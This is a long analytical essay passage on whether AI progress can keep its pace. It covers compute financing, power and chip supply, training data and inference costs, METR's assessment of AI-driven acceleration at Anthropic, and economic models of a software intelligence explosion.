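The hyperscalers used to fund most of this spending from their profits. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they will have to fund any growth in spending from higher earnings, savings or outside investors.

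Outside investors have been willing to lend so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's AI chips, which a specially created company buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are used, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 8.5% interest on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks that protection, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The remaining $15.2 billion of the total pays for data centres, with conditional support from Google.

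Epoch AI takes this as evidence that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for deals of tens of billions of dollars, but it's weaker evidence about trillions. Broadcom and Google can guarantee these loans because they can afford sums of this size, and both earn money from the AI boom. If demand for AI fell, they would have to pay out on the guarantees just as their own sales dropped.

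The money must eventually come from customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is also growing fast, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to figures listed by Epoch AI.

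Very fast revenue growth is hard to extrapolate. Epoch AI warned that such growth often slows as companies get bigger, and noted that Anthropic's had already slowed from 10-fold a year to 7-fold after July 2025. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in one quarter. But even tripling every year can't last long. At that rate, the two companies' combined revenue of about $72 billion would pass 1% of current world output in late 2028 and 10% around the end of 2030. By then, either AI will be transforming the economy or the growth will have stopped, which are the two outcomes Todd described.

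### Power, buildings and chips

Epoch AI calculates that, on current trends, the largest training runs would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the biggest power plants generate. At about $38 billion per gigawatt, building that much data centre capacity would cost around $380 billion. OpenAI's total capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and the company internally forecasts "low double digits" of gigawatts for 2027.

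The world has enough electricity for this growth. Epoch AI projects that AI data centres will use between 1.2% and 2.4% of global electricity demand in 2030. Getting several gigawatts to the right place quickly is harder. US developers have historically needed two to six years to build a large power plant, although on-site gas turbines, or solar panels with batteries, can be quicker.

In an earlier essay, Epoch AI argues that such delays will slow growth before money runs out. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A very large data centre takes one to three years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and seeing whether it pays. Investors will probably want to see results before they fund the next step, so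 longer waits mean slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that a trillion-dollar cluster, due around 2030 on the simple trend, would slip to about 2035.

Companies have done better than this so far. When Epoch wrote the essay, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and by November 2026 Epoch put the growth at 3-fold. But the longest delays in the essay are for building chip factories, and the industry hasn't yet reached the scale where it needs new ones. Until recently AI used a small part of the most advanced production lines, so chip makers could increase supply by switching lines from phones and other products, which they can do only once. If the industry needs a new factory in 2030 or 2031, someone has to commit in 2026 to building it.

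Memory is another possible limit. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. A rising share of the cost doesn't prove a shortage, and engineers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists an estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

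### Training data

Nesov and Epoch agree that companies could soon run out of human-written text. Developers now favour "sparse" models, which use only a small part of the network for each token (a word or piece of a word). Sparse models need less compute to reach a given quality, but more text. Nesov estimates that a very sparse model using the compute available in 2026 would ideally train on 400 trillion tokens. The largest disclosed datasets contain about 40 trillion. Repeating a dataset up to five times works nearly as well as having five times as much new text, so 40 trillion tokens could do nearly as much as 200 trillion. The equivalent model for 2028 would ideally train on 1,400 trillion, and repeating 40 trillion tokens enough times to reach that total probably wouldn't work well.

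Epoch AI thinks companies can fill the gap. Images, audio and video might expand the supply of training data tenfold, if learning from them improves the abilities that companies care about. Models can also produce their own by attempting problems with checkable answers. Epoch cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of human-supplied tokens to generate trillions for its R1 model.

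This works only if practice on such problems teaches a model something new, which Nesov doubts. He cites an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after this kind of training, and counted a success if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggests that the training made models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally, and that the original model's abilities would limit what training could achieve. Time horizons have grown several-fold since Nesov wrote, which makes a low limit less likely, though better pretraining could explain some of that growth. A shortage of data seems less likely than a shortage of money to end the current pace before 2030.

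### The cost of longer reasoning

Companies can also get better results from a model by letting it work longer on each task. Toby Ord argues that they now rely on this and that it's becoming expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains his argument and responds to it.

Ord starts from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing how scores on a mathematics competition rise with two uses of compute. Letting the model reason with 100 times as much compute raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is roughly half the gain, so matching the gain from longer reasoning would take 10,000 times (100 × 100) as much reinforcement learning. Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps largely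 by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of its charts, the slopes come from a few data points, and better algorithms can change those slopes. In one study, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a newer training method as with an older one, though the study used much less compute than OpenAI did.

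Epoch also replies that the cost of any given ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score around 27% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much. At the 10-fold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch admits that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models that learn from larger ones tend to do better on tests than on other work.

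Both sides can be right, because one is talking about the cost of existing abilities, which falls quickly, and the other about the cost of the newest ones, which stays high. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score has dropped very fast, but that much of the progress in top scores came from using more expensive models.

That would be a serious obstacle if using the newest AI abilities cost more than paying people to do the same work, but so far it doesn't. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why the cost of a task might rise. A company may be using more compute on a task of the same size, which eventually becomes too expensive. Or the AI may be doing a bigger task, which a human would also have charged more for. In a separate post, Redwood Research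 estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as human workers on tasks the models complete half the time, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. Even after paying for failed attempts and for someone to check the results, a company would still save a lot of money.

A shortage of chips could still push prices up. In May, Epoch AI expected a "compute crunch", with the best models becoming more expensive and everyday users moving to smaller ones. Hourly chip rental prices had already risen by about 30% in 2026. A crunch would delay the use of advanced AI in ordinary businesses more than its use inside an AI company, which can reserve chips for its own research before serving customers. But doing so would reduce the revenue it needs to buy the next generation of chips.

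## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI progress could keep its pace after 2030 even if companies can't keep multiplying their compute, provided AI takes over enough of the research. Until November 2026, nearly all the evidence on how much AI is speeding up research came from the companies themselves. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence so far. METR claimed that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before and that AI is the main reason. The public evidence for the speedup is fairly good, but there is little to show that AI is the main cause.

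### What METR examined

METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. According to a METR summary that Zvi reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data METR saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency over time, training compute, headcount, lines of code, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

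In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. It could publish its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap.

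Zvi suspects that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. It may be, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project share even the headline estimate.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Anthropic's AI progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

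METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it reflects METR's view of all the evidence, while the interval covers only the statistical error in fitting trend lines to one index.

The statistical interval also doesn't account for the choice of method, which changes the estimate a lot. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. A speedup of 1.9 would mean that Anthropic now makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 23 months, compared with about 17 months for a speedup of 1.4.

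Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so comparing it with them understates its recent progress. METR leaves both explanations open, and it would be rash to quote the 1.9 without the 1.4.

METR also worries that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies an old trend of about 15. If the company's normal pace were 20 points a year, the new trend would be only 1.45 times as fast.

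AECI covers tasks with clear right answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work. But METR mentions evidence that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects, and that some growth rates have recently risen again.

### Why the unreleased models matter

The public models also show a speed-up, but it's unclear from them what kind. By Anthropic's own calculation, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model from a smaller family, scored close to that trend. Someone looking only at released models could say that Anthropic had built one unusually strong model and that its pace hadn't otherwise changed. Zvi never believed this but considered it a reasonable position.

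A one-off jump and a lasting acceleration can produce the same score at first, but later scores will differ. Suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year and that pace doubled in October 2025. A model finished in April 2026 would score 7.5 points above the old trend, and one finished in October 2026 would score 15 points above it. If scores instead jumped once by 7.5 points in April 2026 and otherwise kept rising at the old pace, the October model would still be only 7.5 points above the old trend.

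METR saw scores for three models that Anthropic had built but not released, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three are better than any model the public has seen. The system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

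These models are evidence against a single jump with no later acceleration, but they fit a jump followed by faster growth rather well. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, also matched the data. He also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models, and took them to be variants of those models. If he is right, the chart has fewer independent points than it seems. There are too few models to tell with much confidence whether the lasting slope is 1.6 or 1.9 times the earlier one.

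### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but it calls this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the 80% estimate implies that it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help.

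Doubling the pace of progress without speeding up compute growth would require algorithms to improve much more than twice as fast. In the previous section's illustrative numbers, compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growth of 15 × 15, or 225-fold, a year. If compute still grew 5-fold, algorithms would have to improve 45-fold a year, which is about 3.5 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

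METR argues more generally that a large acceleration would be surprising. Progress depends heavily on compute and research has diminishing returns, so some other input would probably have to grow remarkably, and massive use of AI could be that input. But the size of the required change is also a reason to doubt the measurement. If Anthropic has become better at training models for the kinds of task in the index, AECI could rise twice as fast even if algorithms in general improved far less than 45-fold a year.

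The most serious challenge to the 80% figure is in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress on the public index had already sped up once, by 90%, when reasoning models arrived in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The writer nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025 and is visible in the public index. It looks much like OpenAI's, with the slope suddenly doubling and growth fairly steady before and after. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So Anthropic may simply have got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later.

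Rodriguez argues that a one-time cause, such as a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough, may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has continued. That doesn't really answer nostalgebraist. OpenAI's faster growth also continued after 2024, so a new training method can evidently raise the growth rate for a long time.

OpenAI's staff also use AI agents heavily, so if such help roughly doubles the pace of progress, OpenAI's progress should have sped up a second time by now. But its internal index has recently risen less than a fifth faster than Epoch's trend for the frontier since late 2024, although this comparison mixes two versions of the index. Anthropic may use AI much better than OpenAI does, but a late gain from reinforcement learning is a simpler explanation for the difference.

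If a new training method caused the faster growth, the trend line should stay straight at its new, steeper slope, whereas if AI assistance caused it, the line should keep bending upwards as the assistants improve. METR has mentioned that growth rates recently rose again, which favours AI assistance if it holds up, but the public can't check this claim.

Naam's other explanation is that Anthropic sped up largely by catching up with the leaders, since a company that is behind can copy proven methods. This probably accounts for some of the earlier gains, but the effect should have faded once Anthropic reached the frontier, and the models it finished between July and October show no obvious return to the old pace. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think a good part of the speed-up probably comes from companies investing money and other resources faster. They don't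 settle how much comes from AI. METR's finding on training compute counts against part of this explanation, since METR saw Anthropic's actual figures, but companies also spend money on things other than training compute.

It would be hard to defend 80% over, say, 40% using only the public evidence. METR's judgement still deserves some weight because its staff saw the records on headcount and algorithms and, according to Zvi, hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration.

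### One worker's productivity and a company's pace

Anthropic's staff report much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. According to Infobae, people answered with little effort, and an individual's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

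Even an accurate figure of 12 wouldn't make AI progress 12 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to run experiments, and AI assistance doesn't give them more chips. Compute for training separately supplies much of the growth in capability. A rough formula shows how much is lost along the way:

overall pace = 0.6 + 0.4 × u^a

Here u is the uplift, or how many times more productive the staff are with AI. The exponent a is how strongly research output responds to extra labour when experiment compute is fixed. At a = 0.5, four times the labour gives twice the output. The 0.6 and 0.4 are the shares of compute and algorithms in the illustrative numbers above.

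| Uplift | Overall pace if a = 0.3 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.40 | 1.66 |
| 6 | 1.28 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 1.44 | 1.99 | 2.88 |

An uplift of 12 closely fits METR's estimate of 2 at the middle value of a, but at other values it would fit 1.4 or 2.9. The polls therefore do little to narrow the range, even if every employee answered correctly.

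METR's central guesses are that the pace has doubled and that AI supplies 80% of the increase, which means AI alone must raise the pace to 1.8. Under the formula, that takes an uplift of about 9 when a is 0.5, and nearly 5 when a is 0.7. Anthropic's staff had earlier claimed a smaller uplift, of 4, from Mythos, and Redwood Research considered even that very unlikely. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the company would have to value keeping its AI no more and no less than having every technical employee work without AI but do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The internal models of October are stronger than Mythos was, and AI may also help researchers get more out of each experiment, which the formula leaves out. But anyone who shares Redwood's doubts about the uplift of 4 should probably expect AI's share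 of the acceleration to be below 80%.

Code output gives another way to estimate uplift. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025. If half the new lines are padding, the real increase is 4-fold and the estimated uplift is smaller. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked the maths but no other person did. An uplift only slightly above 2 would raise the overall pace by about a quarter at most.

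### How much of the research AI does

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% figure can't be converted directly into a speed-up, because the tasks Claude leads may be the easier ones or ones that weren't delaying other work.

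OpenAI made a comparable claim in the same month, saying it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. More than half of its agents' successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours needed someone to step in. Like a human intern, the system works with researchers rather than replacing them.

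Naam thinks such claims make the systems sound far more capable than they are. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is generous because he adjusted it for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Converting index scores into time horizons gives estimates 33 times as long as his OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as his Google figure.

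These numbers count more against imminent full automation than against METR's findings. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and an assistant can be very useful without being able to work alone all day. A researcher who hands over twenty 15-minute tasks a day saves five hours of work, minus the time spent checking the results and redoing failed tasks. McCandlish likewise says METR concluded that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

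Naam's evidence on growth is a bigger problem for METR. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents could do reliably grew slowly, while Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift had doubled in a few months. It seems more likely that the polls exaggerate than that the two companies really differ that much.

Naam also calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to redact the best evidence while saying that AI may soon double its pace of progress. He can test OpenAI's claims only because OpenAI has published success rates by task length over many months.

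### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The size of the acceleration has practical consequences for Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises as two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
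2. This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Rodriguez reports that by the time Anthropic gets there, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

Anthropic's risk report in August judged that the company's models were still short of the threshold. METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic then raised its own estimates. Its September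 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and in early November the company said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. Her reading is reasonable, though the baselines differ. METR compares the present with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained before AI helped much. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a faster rate than METR's baseline, a doubling on METR's measure would be less than a doubling on the policy's. The second condition is easier to meet. It requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so Anthropic could cross the threshold even if AI's share were well below 80%.

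McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that it's hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy.

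## Would automated research keep accelerating or run into limits?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than any person would design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. It might not if ideas become harder to find or research runs short of something AI can't supply, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace doesn't settle this, because the pace could double once and then stay the same.

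### The basic model

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adapt a standard model of economic growth to AI research. Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let E be the effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out constants:

growth rate of S = E^a / S^b

The exponent a measures how strongly the pace responds to extra effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips. The exponent b measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the software improves.

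While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, better software provides more research labour on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of E gives:

growth rate of S = S^(a − b)

If a is larger than b, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and if a is smaller, it falls. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = a/b, with 1 as the dividing line.

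Each doubling of S takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for b = 1, with times in multiples of the first doubling time.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | First ten doublings together (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 0.29 | 5.8 |
| 1 | the same | 1 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 6.5 | 30 |

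If the first doubling took three months, ten doublings would take about a year and a half at r = 1.2 and seven and a half years at r = 0.7.

r determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down, while how sharply depends on the difference between a and b. If a is 0.5 and r is 1.2, then b is about 0.42 and each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, a much gentler acceleration than the one in the table.

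The model holds the number of chips fixed, although companies are still adding more. It treats AI ability as a single number and assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. It leaves out the possibility that a breakthrough changes how AI works, or that current methods stop producing gains. It also starts from full automation, whereas today's AI mostly assists people.

### What r might be

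We can roughly estimate r from past growth rates. When software improves at a steady pace, growing effort exactly offsets growing difficulty, so a times the growth rate of effort equals b times the growth rate of S. Therefore, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality tripled each year while effort doubled, r would be log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6.

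Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, made this comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the best algorithms of 2017 could match the results of the best of 2012 with one eighteenth of the computing power to run, which means efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1.

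Researchers at Epoch AI were less confident. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) summarises their finding that r could exceed 1, but that the evidence is imperfect and differs between fields. The two Forethought papers draw heavily on Epoch's estimates, so they are not independent confirmation.

The historical comparison also overstates the effect of adding researchers, because their compute for experiments grew over the same years and produced some of the progress. Davidson and Houlden lower their estimate of r to account for this, and raise it because AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous. Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after full automation. They acknowledge that guesswork heavily influences their results.

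An r above 1 can't last forever, because software can't improve without limit. Davidson and Houlden place the ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. In their model, r falls by the same amount each time software improves twofold, and reaches zero at the ceiling. Starting from their median estimate of 1.2, r would drop to 1 after a sixth of those factors of ten, when software had improved between 10-fold and about 500-fold. Progress would accelerate until that point and slow down afterward.

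The initial jump in speed may therefore matter more than r does. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect it to speed up software progress only 8-fold, with a range of 2 to 32. If r is 0.7 and b is 1, software progress that begins at 8 times its old pace would not slow to that old pace until software had doubled ten times, a thousandfold improvement. A forecaster who thinks r is below 1 should still expect much faster progress than usual for a year or two if AI ever fully automates the research.

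Across all their assumptions, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that at least three years' worth of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth would. These estimates apply only if full automation happens, and they don't cover when it would.

### Do more researchers help without more chips?

Experiments need compute, so a company with a million automated researchers but no more chips than before might leave most of them waiting to run experiments. This is the main objection to a software-driven explosion, and it is weaker the more easily thinking can replace experiments.

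Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. The table shows how much total research input grows if a company adds researchers but no compute. It uses a standard formula in which labour and compute start out equally important.

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (labour replaces compute easily) | 4.3-fold | 266-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
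| 0.5 (labour replaces compute poorly) | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |

In the last row, no number of extra researchers could more than double research input. Whitfill and Wu show that when the elasticity is below 1, software progress can explode on fixed compute only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think that's implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion on their own. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1.

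Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute can replace researchers, using AI companies' past spending. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded by shifting strongly towards compute, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would make the objection weak.

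But bigger models may need bigger experiments. Whitfill and Wu ran a second version that counts only the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. So the same 27 yearly observations support either side, depending on what counts as an experiment.

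The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed much over time. Cunningham and colleagues list an Epoch estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. Those categories may not exactly match Whitfill and Wu's, but outsiders know little about how these companies use their chips.

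Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every year. That works only if small experiments are enough. An AI company will use the same improvements to improve its best model, so an experiment close to that model's size will take as much of the company's compute as before.

The answer depends mainly on whether researchers can predict results in large models from results in small ones. If they can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu note that a one-off gain like this doesn't change the long-run condition. But AI that kept getting better at extrapolating would keep loosening the limit.

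Some evidence suggests that small experiments are a poor guide to algorithmic progress in large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many of the improvements helped mainly because companies were also building bigger models. If compute stopped growing, some of that progress would stop too, and estimates of r based on past progress would be too high.

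Training time is a smaller obstacle. Each new generation of AI can take months to train, no matter how quickly researchers design it. Eth and Davidson expect companies to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, and Davidson and Houlden get broadly similar results when they add this to their model.

The objection is strongest if compute is fixed, but compute will keep growing while companies can buy more chips each year. A company that automated its research in 2028 would probably have several times as much compute by 2030. If compute growth then slowed, a shortage of experiments would hold research back more.

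### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

The model above begins once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask what can happen before then. They look for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as staff and training compute stop growing. Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have been growing about 3-fold a year, so they set this to 1.
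- The effect of better algorithms on capability. Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 has added about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a tenfold increase adds about 15.
- The effect of capability on research, meaning the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index. Nobody has measured this well.

With the first two at 1 and 6.5, the third has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

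To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them 4 times as productive. That is a compounding productivity gain of about 9% per point, so the feedback was not yet strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise as models improve.

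The paper's estimates show how much this conclusion depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. In the table, only that pace varies, while research effort always grows 3-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of frontier models | 0.83 | 18% |
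| 3-fold | Pretraining (the figure used in the paper) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training, a 2026 estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

The 9% gain per point, which would already be enough in the last row, is almost certainly too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated their uplift, and labour is only one input to research. If salaries are about a third of the cost, as in one estimate they cite, then making staff 4 times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point, which is too little in every row.

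Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold uplift in October. Spread over 16 points, that would be almost exactly 15% per point. But the internal models are better than Opus 4.8, so the uplift has to be spread over more than 16 points, and the gain per point falls below the threshold. Counting labour as a third of research lowers it to about 5% at most. So the new polls don't overturn the paper's conclusion, even if every respondent was right about their own work.

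Another input may have moved the other way. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies are now increasing research effort much faster than 3-fold a year, and progress hasn't sped up to match, then the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

A measured speed-up doesn't directly show whether automated research will keep accelerating or run into limits. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that more productive research can make progress rapid without making it self-amplifying, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. It also finds that when companies learn from each other's improvements, the industry can become self-amplifying even if no single company is. Both the Cunningham calculation and METR's assessment of Anthropic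 could miss this industry-wide effect.

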